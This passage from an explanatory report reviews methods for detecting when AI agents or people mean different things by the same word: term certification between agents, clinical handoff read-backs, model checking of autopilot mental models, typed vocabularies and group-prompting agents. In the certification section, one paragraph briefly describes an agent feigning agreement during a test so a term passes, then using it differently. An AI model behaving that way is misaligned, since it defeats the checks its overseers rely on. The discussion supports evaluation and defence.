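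Two agents can also use a word in the same way without having similar representations. Suppose a third robot gives the chanterelle a 1, the cep a 9, the fly agaric a −8 and the death cap a −1. It labels every mushroom as Robot 1 does, but the rank correlation between the two robots' distances is −0.09.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that representation and behaviour can come apart in this way in simple two-layer networks. Such a network multiplies its input x by one table of weights, W₁, to get an internal representation, and then by another, W₂, to get its output. For any invertible matrix Q,

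(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so Q can change the internal representation without changing the output. The researchers even arranged a network's representations in the shape of an elephant while it continued to do its task perfectly. Conversely, changing only W₂ gives a different output from the same representation. Internal similarity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement in use.

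Real networks may have less freedom than this. Braun and colleagues found that a network that must keep working when its weights are slightly disturbed has to use a representation suited to its task. Coping with noisy inputs or doing well on new examples does not impose the same limit. Shared practical constraints may therefore help explain why networks often have similar representations even though their behaviour does not require it.

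In *Understanding Is a Process*, Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) argue that only natural-language questions can establish what an artificial agent understands, and that several are needed because an agent can pass any single test without understanding. They are right that one test is not enough, but a leaky "bone spurs" unit could pass any number of questions about bone spurs. Checking what else the unit's score predicts would reveal the problem.

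Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Usama and Chang trained a method on one model and used it to predict, from another model's activations, whether that model would answer correctly. The predictions were 66 per cent accurate, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed this information, only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the answers changed. An experiment that changes a representation and observes the effect, as with soccer and rugby, is better evidence than a similarity score.

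Internal measurements can also help researchers choose which cases to test. Robots 1 and 3 give all four mushrooms the same labels, but their internal numbers give a reason to prefer Robot 1. Robot 3 puts the chanterelle at 1 and the death cap at −1, just on either side of the line between edible and poisonous, so a little dirt on the camera could be enough to make it confuse the two. A researcher who had seen those numbers would know to test Robot 3 with a dirty death cap.

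## Trials of methods for detecting and repairing divergence

A developer can rarely test every case to find out whether two agents mean the same thing by a word, so they have to decide which cases to test, how many, and how much disagreement to tolerate. Other methods are meant to detect differences while people or agents are working, or to prevent them through the design of the system. Researchers have tested several of these methods, but seldom on words they knew had different meanings for the people or agents involved.

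### Certifying one word at a time

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist can then say "Gavagai?" in various situations and note whether a speaker assents or dissents. The word's stimulus meaning for that speaker consists of the situations that prompt assent and those that prompt dissent. Quine argued that two expressions can have the same stimulus meaning and still refer to different things. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" prompt assent in the same situations, because nobody sees one without the other. Comparing stimulus meanings therefore shows whether people use a word in the same way, but not whether they represent the same thing by it. Agreement in use is enough for a team that only needs to act alike.

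Schoenegger and colleagues turned this idea into a test for pairs of artificial agents. In one of their examples, a policy agent tells an execution agent to flag "high-risk" cases. The policy agent means anything that causes concern, but the execution agent flags only severe cases, and both believe they are enforcing the same policy. Their protocol is meant to find such words before the agents start work:

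1. Collect events that both agents can observe, and give each event a public identifier.
2. Ask each agent whether the term fits each event. It can answer yes, no or neutral.
3. Record every answer in a ledger that outsiders can check.
4. Count the events on which neither agent was neutral (k), and those among them on which one said yes and the other no (c).
5. Calculate an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction, and certify the term if the bound is no higher than a chosen threshold.

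For decisions on which they have to agree, the agents then use only certified terms.

The bound is necessary because two agents may contradict each other less often in a sample than they would over all events. Schoenegger and colleagues use the Wilson formula:

u = [p̂ + z² ÷ 2k + z × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ k + z² ÷ 4k²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ k)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, c ÷ k, and z depends on the confidence level. For 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.645. If the agents never contradict each other, the formula reduces to

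u = z² ÷ (k + z²) = 2.706 ÷ (k + 2.706).

With a threshold of 5 per cent, a term without contradictions passes after 52 comparisons, since 2.706 ÷ 54.706 ≈ 0.0495.

Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that the true rate for a certified term is within the threshold with at least the chosen confidence. But Wilson's formula is an approximation, so the guarantee is approximate too. The following calculation is this report's own. If two agents contradict each other on 5 per cent of all events, the chance that 52 comparisons reveal no contradiction is 0.95⁵², or about 6.9 per cent, when it should be no more than 5. An exact binomial bound would require 59 comparisons. The same problem is slightly smaller when the sample contains a contradiction or two:

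| Contradictions found | Comparisons needed (Wilson) | Chance that a term with a true rate of 5% passes | Comparisons needed (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 6.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 6.4% | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 6.2% | 124 |

Anyone using the protocol for something important might as well use the exact bound, since it takes only seven more comparisons and its guarantee holds.

The researchers first tried the protocol on simulated agents with six colour words. Each run had 400 events for certification and 600 for measuring the result. To imitate the inconsistency of real models, they made 5 per cent of answers neutral and reversed 1 per cent of the rest.

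| Difference between the agents | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Terms certified, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate drift | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Under moderate drift, certification removed all the disagreement beyond what noise alone would cause, but it also removed more than half of the vocabulary. Even agents with identical meanings lost over a third of theirs, because the test can't always distinguish a noisy answer from a different meaning. The 1.8 per cent in the bottom row makes certification look more successful than it was, since no term passed in 95 of the 100 runs. Refusing to certify anything was the right result for agents with random meanings, but it left them with no vocabulary to use.

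The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on different examples of content moderation. This time the threshold was 6 per cent, and only two of the six terms passed, "benign" and "sensitive". The terms "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. Disagreement on new events fell from 5.3 to 2.6 per cent, but moderators who could use only the certified terms would have trouble deciding what to remove.

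The improvement is also uncertain. The researchers measured it on 50 events, which allow at most 100 comparisons for two terms, so a rate of 2.6 per cent can come from only one or two contradictions. The certification sample was small as well. With 120 events and a threshold of 6 per cent, a term fails if it has more than two contradictions. A term with a true rate of 2 per cent would therefore fail about 43 per cent of the time, so some of the four rejected terms may have been safe to use.

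### What a certificate can miss

The protocol guarantees a low rate of contradiction only for events like those in the sample. Suppose a developer had tested "stable" on the two agents that handled Substation 7, who disagree about ten of the 100 possible states. If the developer drew 52 states at random from all 100, with equal probability, the word would pass without a contradiction only about 0.4 per cent of the time. If the developer drew them from the records of routine work, which never reaches those ten states, the word would pass every time. The agents would then still cause the blackout, even though the ledger was complete and anyone could check its arithmetic.

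A rate also counts every contradiction equally, however serious it is. Two agents may agree on 99 per cent of events and differ on the 1 per cent in which somebody could die. A developer could add rare and dangerous events to the sample and certify them separately, but this would cover only the events the developer had thought of.

The protocol can also miss disagreements when an agent answers "neutral". If the communications agent had done so for the ten fragile states, the protocol would have counted no contradictions. Both agents must give a definite answer on a minimum share of the events on which at least one does, but the simulations set this minimum at only 10 per cent. An agent that answers "neutral" in a test may still have to choose when it writes an announcement.

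Agents can also agree on the parts of a phrase but differ on the whole. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that two agents might both pass tests on "high" and "risk" but apply "high-risk" to different cases. Certifying each phrase as its own term would address this, but the number of possible phrases grows much faster than the number of words. Context causes a similar problem. "Sensitive" may mean one thing in medicine and another in politics, so a test with only medical events would not reveal whether agents apply the word differently to political ones.

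Meanings can change after certification, for example when a developer updates one of the models. In a simulation of 50 periods, the researchers changed how one agent used a term in the tenth period. When the agents kept their old list of certified terms, disagreement rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. Retesting the terms on new events removed the changed term and brought disagreement back to about 2 per cent, but the average number of certified terms fell from 4.4 to 3.5. To recover lost terms, the researchers had one agent adopt the other's meaning and then repeated the test, which raised the average to 4.0.

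The rule for choosing whose meaning to adopt is crude. The agent with more definite answers on record wins, so the rule favours confidence and experience, not accuracy. A communications agent that had judged thousands of times whether something was "stable" would impose its meaning on the grid agent, and the two would then agree that a fragile substation could not be called stable. That might be harmless, but the same rule could make an engineer adopt a press officer's idea of "safe". Schoenegger and colleagues call the mechanism a sketch and say that real systems may need something better.

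Finally, the protocol relies on honest answers. An agent could pretend to agree so that a term passes, then use it differently later. The researchers thought this was probably beyond current systems, because the agent would have to recognise the test and keep up the deception. That judgement may soon be out of date. For more capable agents, they suggest random timing and hidden test events. A more ordinary problem is that a model can, without any deception, answer questions about a concept correctly and still misapply it in a task, as the Potemkin experiments found with definitions. Yes-or-no answers about events are closer to real use than definitions are, but it would be more informative to have the agents do their jobs on test events and compare what they do.

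### Repeating and restating

People have easier ways to check a message. In a read-back, the receiver repeats what the sender said, as the Avianca crew did with headings and altitudes. This catches a misheard number but not a difference in meaning. If the receiver instead restates the message in their own words, the sender can compare that with what they meant.

Suppose a doctor going off duty tells a colleague that a child with asthma is "stable", meaning that she has not got worse in the past hour but still needs checking every 30 minutes. If the colleague replies "stable, understood", the doctor learns only that the colleague heard the word. If the colleague instead says "so I can leave her until the morning", the doctor can correct the mistake at once. This restatement exposes the misunderstanding because it says what the colleague plans to do. Replying "so she's doing all right" would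 also put the message in different words, but it would not show the doctor that the colleague had misunderstood.

Hospitals have tested a handoff programme called I-PASS, which ends with the incoming doctor summing up what they have heard. According to Harvard Medical School's *Improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events almost half*, the letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis of the information by the incoming provider.

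Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a handoff programme with trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They recorded errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, then recorded errors for six more at the same time of year as before. The hospitals started at three different times. Nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

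| Rate per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. Harm that better communication could not have prevented hardly changed, so healthier patients or less thorough nurses in the second period are less likely to explain the improvement. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4). Medication errors, the most common kind, did not fall significantly.

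This is good evidence that the programme as a whole helped, although every hospital adopted it and none served as a comparison throughout. It is much weaker evidence for restatement, because the programme also included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play, an online course, new forms for written handoffs, training for senior doctors, observation with feedback, and a campaign with posters and a logo. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which parts mattered most. Doctors also included more information after the change, such as contingency plans, so many of the errors they avoided may have come from missing facts rather than differences in meaning.

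The share of handoffs with a read-back rose significantly at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, which could be chance. More read-backs did not guarantee a measurable improvement, although the study may have been too small to detect one at every hospital.

The researchers' measure is also a problem. Their programme asked for a synthesis, but in the recordings they looked for a "readback" that needed little or no correction. A doctor who repeated the words "stable overnight" could therefore meet the same standard as one who explained what those words meant for the night's work. Needing little correction is a reasonable sign of good communication, but a restatement is most useful when it exposes a misunderstanding that needs correcting.

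Later studies have not separated these steps either. Harvard Medical School reports that adverse events fell by almost half in a follow-up study. *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (ACP Hospitalist, 2022) reports that the study covered 32 hospitals and relied on trainee doctors to report adverse events themselves. The trainees had just learned a method meant to reduce such events, which may have influenced their reports. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* compares about 1,000 surgical patients from before the programme with a similar number from after it, and finds no significant difference in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium. Yet 60 per cent of the staff who answered a survey thought the programme had reduced errors and near misses. Readmissions and complications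 have many causes besides bad handoffs, so the programme could have prevented some errors without affecting these outcomes.

To isolate the effect of restatement, researchers could give every doctor the same training and forms, then randomly assign some to repeat the main points and others to say what they would do next. Some cases would need to include a word that the two doctors are known to understand differently. Otherwise, the trial would mostly measure how well each method recovers forgotten facts.

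### Checking a machine against its user's mental model

A person can't ask an autopilot to restate an instruction, but an engineer can compare the autopilot's rules with what its user believes about them. The computer scientist John Rushby described a way to automate this comparison in 2002, and Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a closely related method the same year.

Suppose a drone has two climbing modes. In "limited" mode, it stops at a height the operator has set. In "free" mode, it climbs until the operator stops it. Turning the speed knob normally changes only the speed, but in the last 50 metres before the set height, it also switches the drone to free mode. This isn't in the manual, so the operator still expects the drone to stop at the set height.

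| Event | Drone's mode | Mode that the operator expects |
|---|---|---|
| The drone starts to climb to 500 metres | limited | limited |
| It passes 450 metres | limited | limited |
| The operator turns the speed knob | free | limited |

An engineer writes down both sets of rules, the drone's and the operator's, as lists of modes and the events that change them. A model checker then runs the two side by side. This is a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a system with a limited number of states. If it reaches a combination in which the modes differ, it prints the events that led there. Here there would be only two events, passing 450 metres and turning the knob.

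Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If the drone climbs from the ground at a steady speed and the operator turns the knob once per flight at a random moment, each flight has a one in ten chance of revealing the problem. A series of ten flights would miss it about 35 per cent of the time.

The drone example is a simplified version of a case Rushby analysed. As an MD-88 airliner was levelling off at its target altitude, the captain adjusted its rate of climb. The autopilot dropped the target, and the aircraft kept climbing. Rushby's model checker found this sequence from a description of the autopilot and a plausible mental model of it.

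The user's model doesn't have to include everything the machine does. Degani and Heymann compared it with a model of the machine only on the distinctions that matter for the user's task. A driver needs to know whether a car is moving forwards or backwards but may not need to know which of several forward gears it is in. Their method looks for states in which the user is wrong about the mode, changes the user doesn't know are possible, and changes the user expects but the machine won't make. All three are failures of agreement in use, and the method can find them before anybody uses the machine.

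Finding out what the user believes is the hard part. An engineer can derive a model from the manual, but experienced users may have forgotten parts of it or learned their own shortcuts. Rushby drew on work by Denis Javaux, who argued that people tend to forget rules they seldom need. An engineer can imitate this by removing a rare condition from the user's model and running the check again. This does not cover users who know the modes but forget which one is active. If the captain of Air Inter 148 knew both descent modes and merely forgot to switch, a check of his knowledge would have found no error.

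The method also works only if somebody can write down the machine's rules. This is realistic for an autopilot panel, but a language model has no list of modes, and its behaviour can depend on the exact wording of a request. Engineers can still check the conventional software around the model, such as the rules for when an agent may act without approval.

### Vocabularies with fixed values

A designer can limit what agents are able to say instead of looking for differences. Chethan (2026) tested this approach in *The Semantic Training Gap* on agents that answer questions about factories, where naming problems are common. One temperature sensor might be "TT-4201" to a process engineer, "%IW64" in the program that controls the machine and "ReflowZone4" in the production database. A program may treat these names as three different sensors.

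The same label can also refer to different things. In Chethan's simulated factories, S4 is the station that glues parts together in an aircraft plant and presses tablets in a drug plant. Two agents that carried the label from one plant to the other would agree in words but act on different machines.

During development, an agent using the language model Qwen3-32B was asked about faults at the bonding station. The database listed this station as S4, and it had the most fault reports on the line that week. The agent searched for "BOND-1", a sensible name that wasn't in the database, and got no results. It concluded that the station had no faults and praised its quality.

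Chethan's solution is a typed vocabulary, a file that lists every station, product and fault code in a factory and how they relate. The software first looks up each name an agent uses. If the name isn't in the file, the software rejects the request and returns the valid options. It then adds the context for that item, such as the faults that can occur at that station. Finally, it attaches this context and the vocabulary's version to the result. All agents in a session have to use the same version, so that one can't work from last month's list of stations while another uses this month's.

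In the trial, the agent answered 72 ordinary questions about six simulated workplaces, once with free text and once with the typed vocabulary. It invented 31 names (43 per cent) with free text and none with the vocabulary.

The zero follows from the design, because the software doesn't accept a name that isn't on the list. The 72 correct answers out of 72 with the vocabulary are more interesting, since an agent can still choose the wrong name from a list. But most of the workplaces had only six stations, and the questions were deliberately straightforward. Chethan says that a plain list of permitted names, without any information about how the items relate, would probably have removed most of the errors. The trial didn't test such a list, and it used only one model.

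The results for free text are also unclear. According to the body of the paper, 27 of the 31 invented names led to empty results, which would leave 41 requests with valid names. But the results table counts the 27 in addition to the 31 and shows only 14 correct answers. The 43 per cent is the same either way, but the share of questions the agent answered correctly without the vocabulary could be very different.

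A typed vocabulary is best at preventing confusion over which thing a name refers to. It helps less with words such as "stable", which both substation agents would enter in a form correctly by their own standards. Somebody would have to notice that the word is a problem, and the designer would have to replace it with questions with more definite answers, such as how much load the substation can carry. Chethan acknowledges that two parts of a company may define "cycle time" differently, and assumes that people have settled such differences before they write the file.

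Chethan estimates that writing a vocabulary for one industry takes four to eight hours once the facts are available, plus one to three days of research. These figures come from small simulated factories Chethan had designed. In an old factory with thousands of machines and undocumented names, finding out what everything is called could take far longer.

### Agents that ask a group to think again

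People on a team often fail to question each other's assumptions, so some researchers have built agents to do it. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2026), a short paper for the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, reports tests of language models that join a discussion and prompt the group to reconsider. The approach comes from *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025), which defines a "frictive state" as one in which members hold contradictory beliefs about something relevant to the task. A "friction intervention" encourages them to slow down and look at the evidence again, without necessarily telling them who is right.

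One of the tasks was Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show, for example, D, A, 4 and 7. The group must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The right cards are A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number can break the rule. Many people want to turn over the 4, perhaps because they think the rule also means that every card with an even number has a vowel. If so, members of a group can discuss "the rule" at length with two different rules in mind. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent asks whether checking the 4 would reveal anything important about vowels, and the group works out that the rule applies in only one direction.

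To train such an agent, the researchers had GPT-4o suggest interventions in simulated discussions and score how much each would help. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer the better of two interventions. Their training method minimises the average of

(1 ÷ 2β − ΔR − ΔR′)²

ΔR measures how much more training has raised the probability of the better intervention than of the worse one when the model also sees a description of the group's disagreement. ΔR′ is the same comparison without the description, and β sets how large the combined preference should be. The aim is to teach the model which disagreements matter and how to respond to them.

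The researchers compared this method, called FAAF, with five common ways of training a model on the same kind of material. Each agent took part in 50 simulated discussions of ten turns. In a second version of the test, the researchers instructed the other participants to acknowledge the agent's suggestions but not act on them.

| How the researchers trained the agent | Correct solutions, ordinary version | Correct solutions, suggestions not acted on |
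|---|---|---|
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 40.9% | 38.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 36.9% | 47.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.5% | 28.3% |
| Identity preference optimisation | 35.2% | 39.1% |

FAAF did best in both versions. In another task, groups worked out the weights of coloured blocks. As with similar mental models, more agreement did not mean more accuracy. Groups agreed on slightly more statements with the agent trained with direct preference optimisation than with FAAF (5.7 against 5.1), but a larger share of those statements was wrong (16.6 per cent against 7.1).

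The lead in the card task is less certain than it looks. The longer version of *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) gives a standard error of one percentage point for the ordinary results. That would fit about 2,500 independent answers, so the researchers seem to have counted every participant's answer at every turn. But answers within one discussion influence each other. With 50 independent discussions, the standard error would be about seven points, and the true uncertainty probably lies between these two figures.

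A larger problem is that every group had an intervening agent, so the trial can show that one agent is better than another, but not that having an agent helps. For four of the six agents, including FAAF, groups were also more successful when instructed not to act on the agent's suggestions. Nath and colleagues take FAAF's result as a sign that it can make up for ignored suggestions. That would explain why groups did no worse, but not why they did better. The instruction may have made participants more independent.

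All the participants were language models, and the researchers call trials with people the next logical step. The agents in these trials questioned the participants at every turn, which people may find tiring. The paper that introduced FAAF warns that interventions at the wrong time distract a group, so a useful agent must also stay quiet at the right times. Programs that infer each member's beliefs from the conversation might help with this timing, if they become reliable enough.

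The trial also doesn't show whether the agents uncovered differences in meaning. The researchers measured how many statements the group accepted and whether its solution was right, but not how each participant understood the rule. An agent can ask "Are we sure about the 4?" and get the group to the right answer without revealing that half the members had misread "every". The group might then make the same mistake with the next rule.

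### Choosing a method

The methods suit different stages of work. Certification, model checking and typed vocabularies require preparation, while the others apply during a conversation.

| Method | What it can detect or prevent | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Contradictory uses of a term on events that both agents judge | Events outside the sample, neutral answers, compound terms, dishonest answers and shared mistakes | At least 52 comparisons per term at a 5% threshold, repeated after changes, and the loss of useful terms |
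| Read-back | Misheard or wrongly copied words | Different meanings behind the same words | A little time for each message |
| Restatement in the receiver's terms | Differences that affect what the receiver says they will do | Differences in cases that nobody mentions | Training, and a sender who listens for mistakes |
| Model checking | Any mismatch that the machine's rules and the user's written model allow | Beliefs missing from the written model, forgetfulness, and machines without clear rules | Experts who can describe both the machine and its user |
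| Typed vocabulary | Names that don't exist, and names that refer to different things in different places | Permitted words that people or agents understand differently | Hours or days of writing for a small system, then regular updates |
| Agent that prompts a group to reconsider | Conflicting beliefs and assumptions that it thinks to question | Assumptions that nobody questions, including the agent | Training the agent, slower discussion and possible distraction |
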